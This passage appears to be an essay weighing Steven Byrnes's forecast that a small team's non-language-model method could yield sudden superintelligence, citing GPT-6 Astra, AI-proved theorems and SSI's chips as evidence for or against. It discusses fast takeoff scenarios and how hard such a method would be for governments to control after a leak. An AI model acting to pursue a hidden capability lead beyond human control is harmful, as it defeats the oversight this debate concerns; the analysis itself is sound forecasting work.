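When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced the start of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). That announcement alone shouldn't change Byrnes's mind, since he had predicted that companies would use "AGI" in their marketing until the term meant nothing.

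The models' abilities are better evidence, and much of it counts against Byrnes. Someone replying to his post in 2025 complained that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, was wrong more than 95% of the time when asked to prove anything difficult. A year and a half later, AI was helping to prove theorems that nobody had been able to prove before. It's hard to maintain that such systems can't go beyond human knowledge, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and a model can practise without human examples. Byrnes might still be right about work that is harder to check, such as running a company. His view that language models would remain ordinary research tools looks weaker now that METR credits AI with most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

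If an AI built on a language model founded and ran a billion-dollar company by itself, that would refute his main premise. The bet would also look weaker if new methods kept arriving as additions to language models, or if SSI used its new chips to train a fairly ordinary language model. If SSI does have a model that learns continually, and the large companies copy it within months, the idea will have mattered but SSI will have gained little from it.

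The clearest evidence for this scenario would be a system that learned on a few dozen chips, without text from people or from a stronger model, and then did valuable work that the leading models could not. Excluding such text matters because a small group can already get impressive results cheaply by training on a large model's output. Rapid improvement over the following weeks would also support Byrnes's account of takeoff.

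We can infer less from a lack of such evidence than one might hope, because Byrnes expects the method to look useless until shortly before it becomes superintelligent. He therefore predicts years without visible progress, and his range runs to 2050. As language models improve, a rival method could go unnoticed for longer because it would have to outperform better models. But much more capable AI would also already exist when it arrived, which leaves less room for a huge sudden lead.

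Byrnes says he doesn't much care whether people or language models find the new method. This matters a great deal for the build-it-first plan, because a company with hundreds of thousands of automated researchers would probably find the method before a careful team of ten. It may matter less for governments, because if the method really runs on a gaming card, a leak from a large company would make it just as hard to control as a small team's discovery would.
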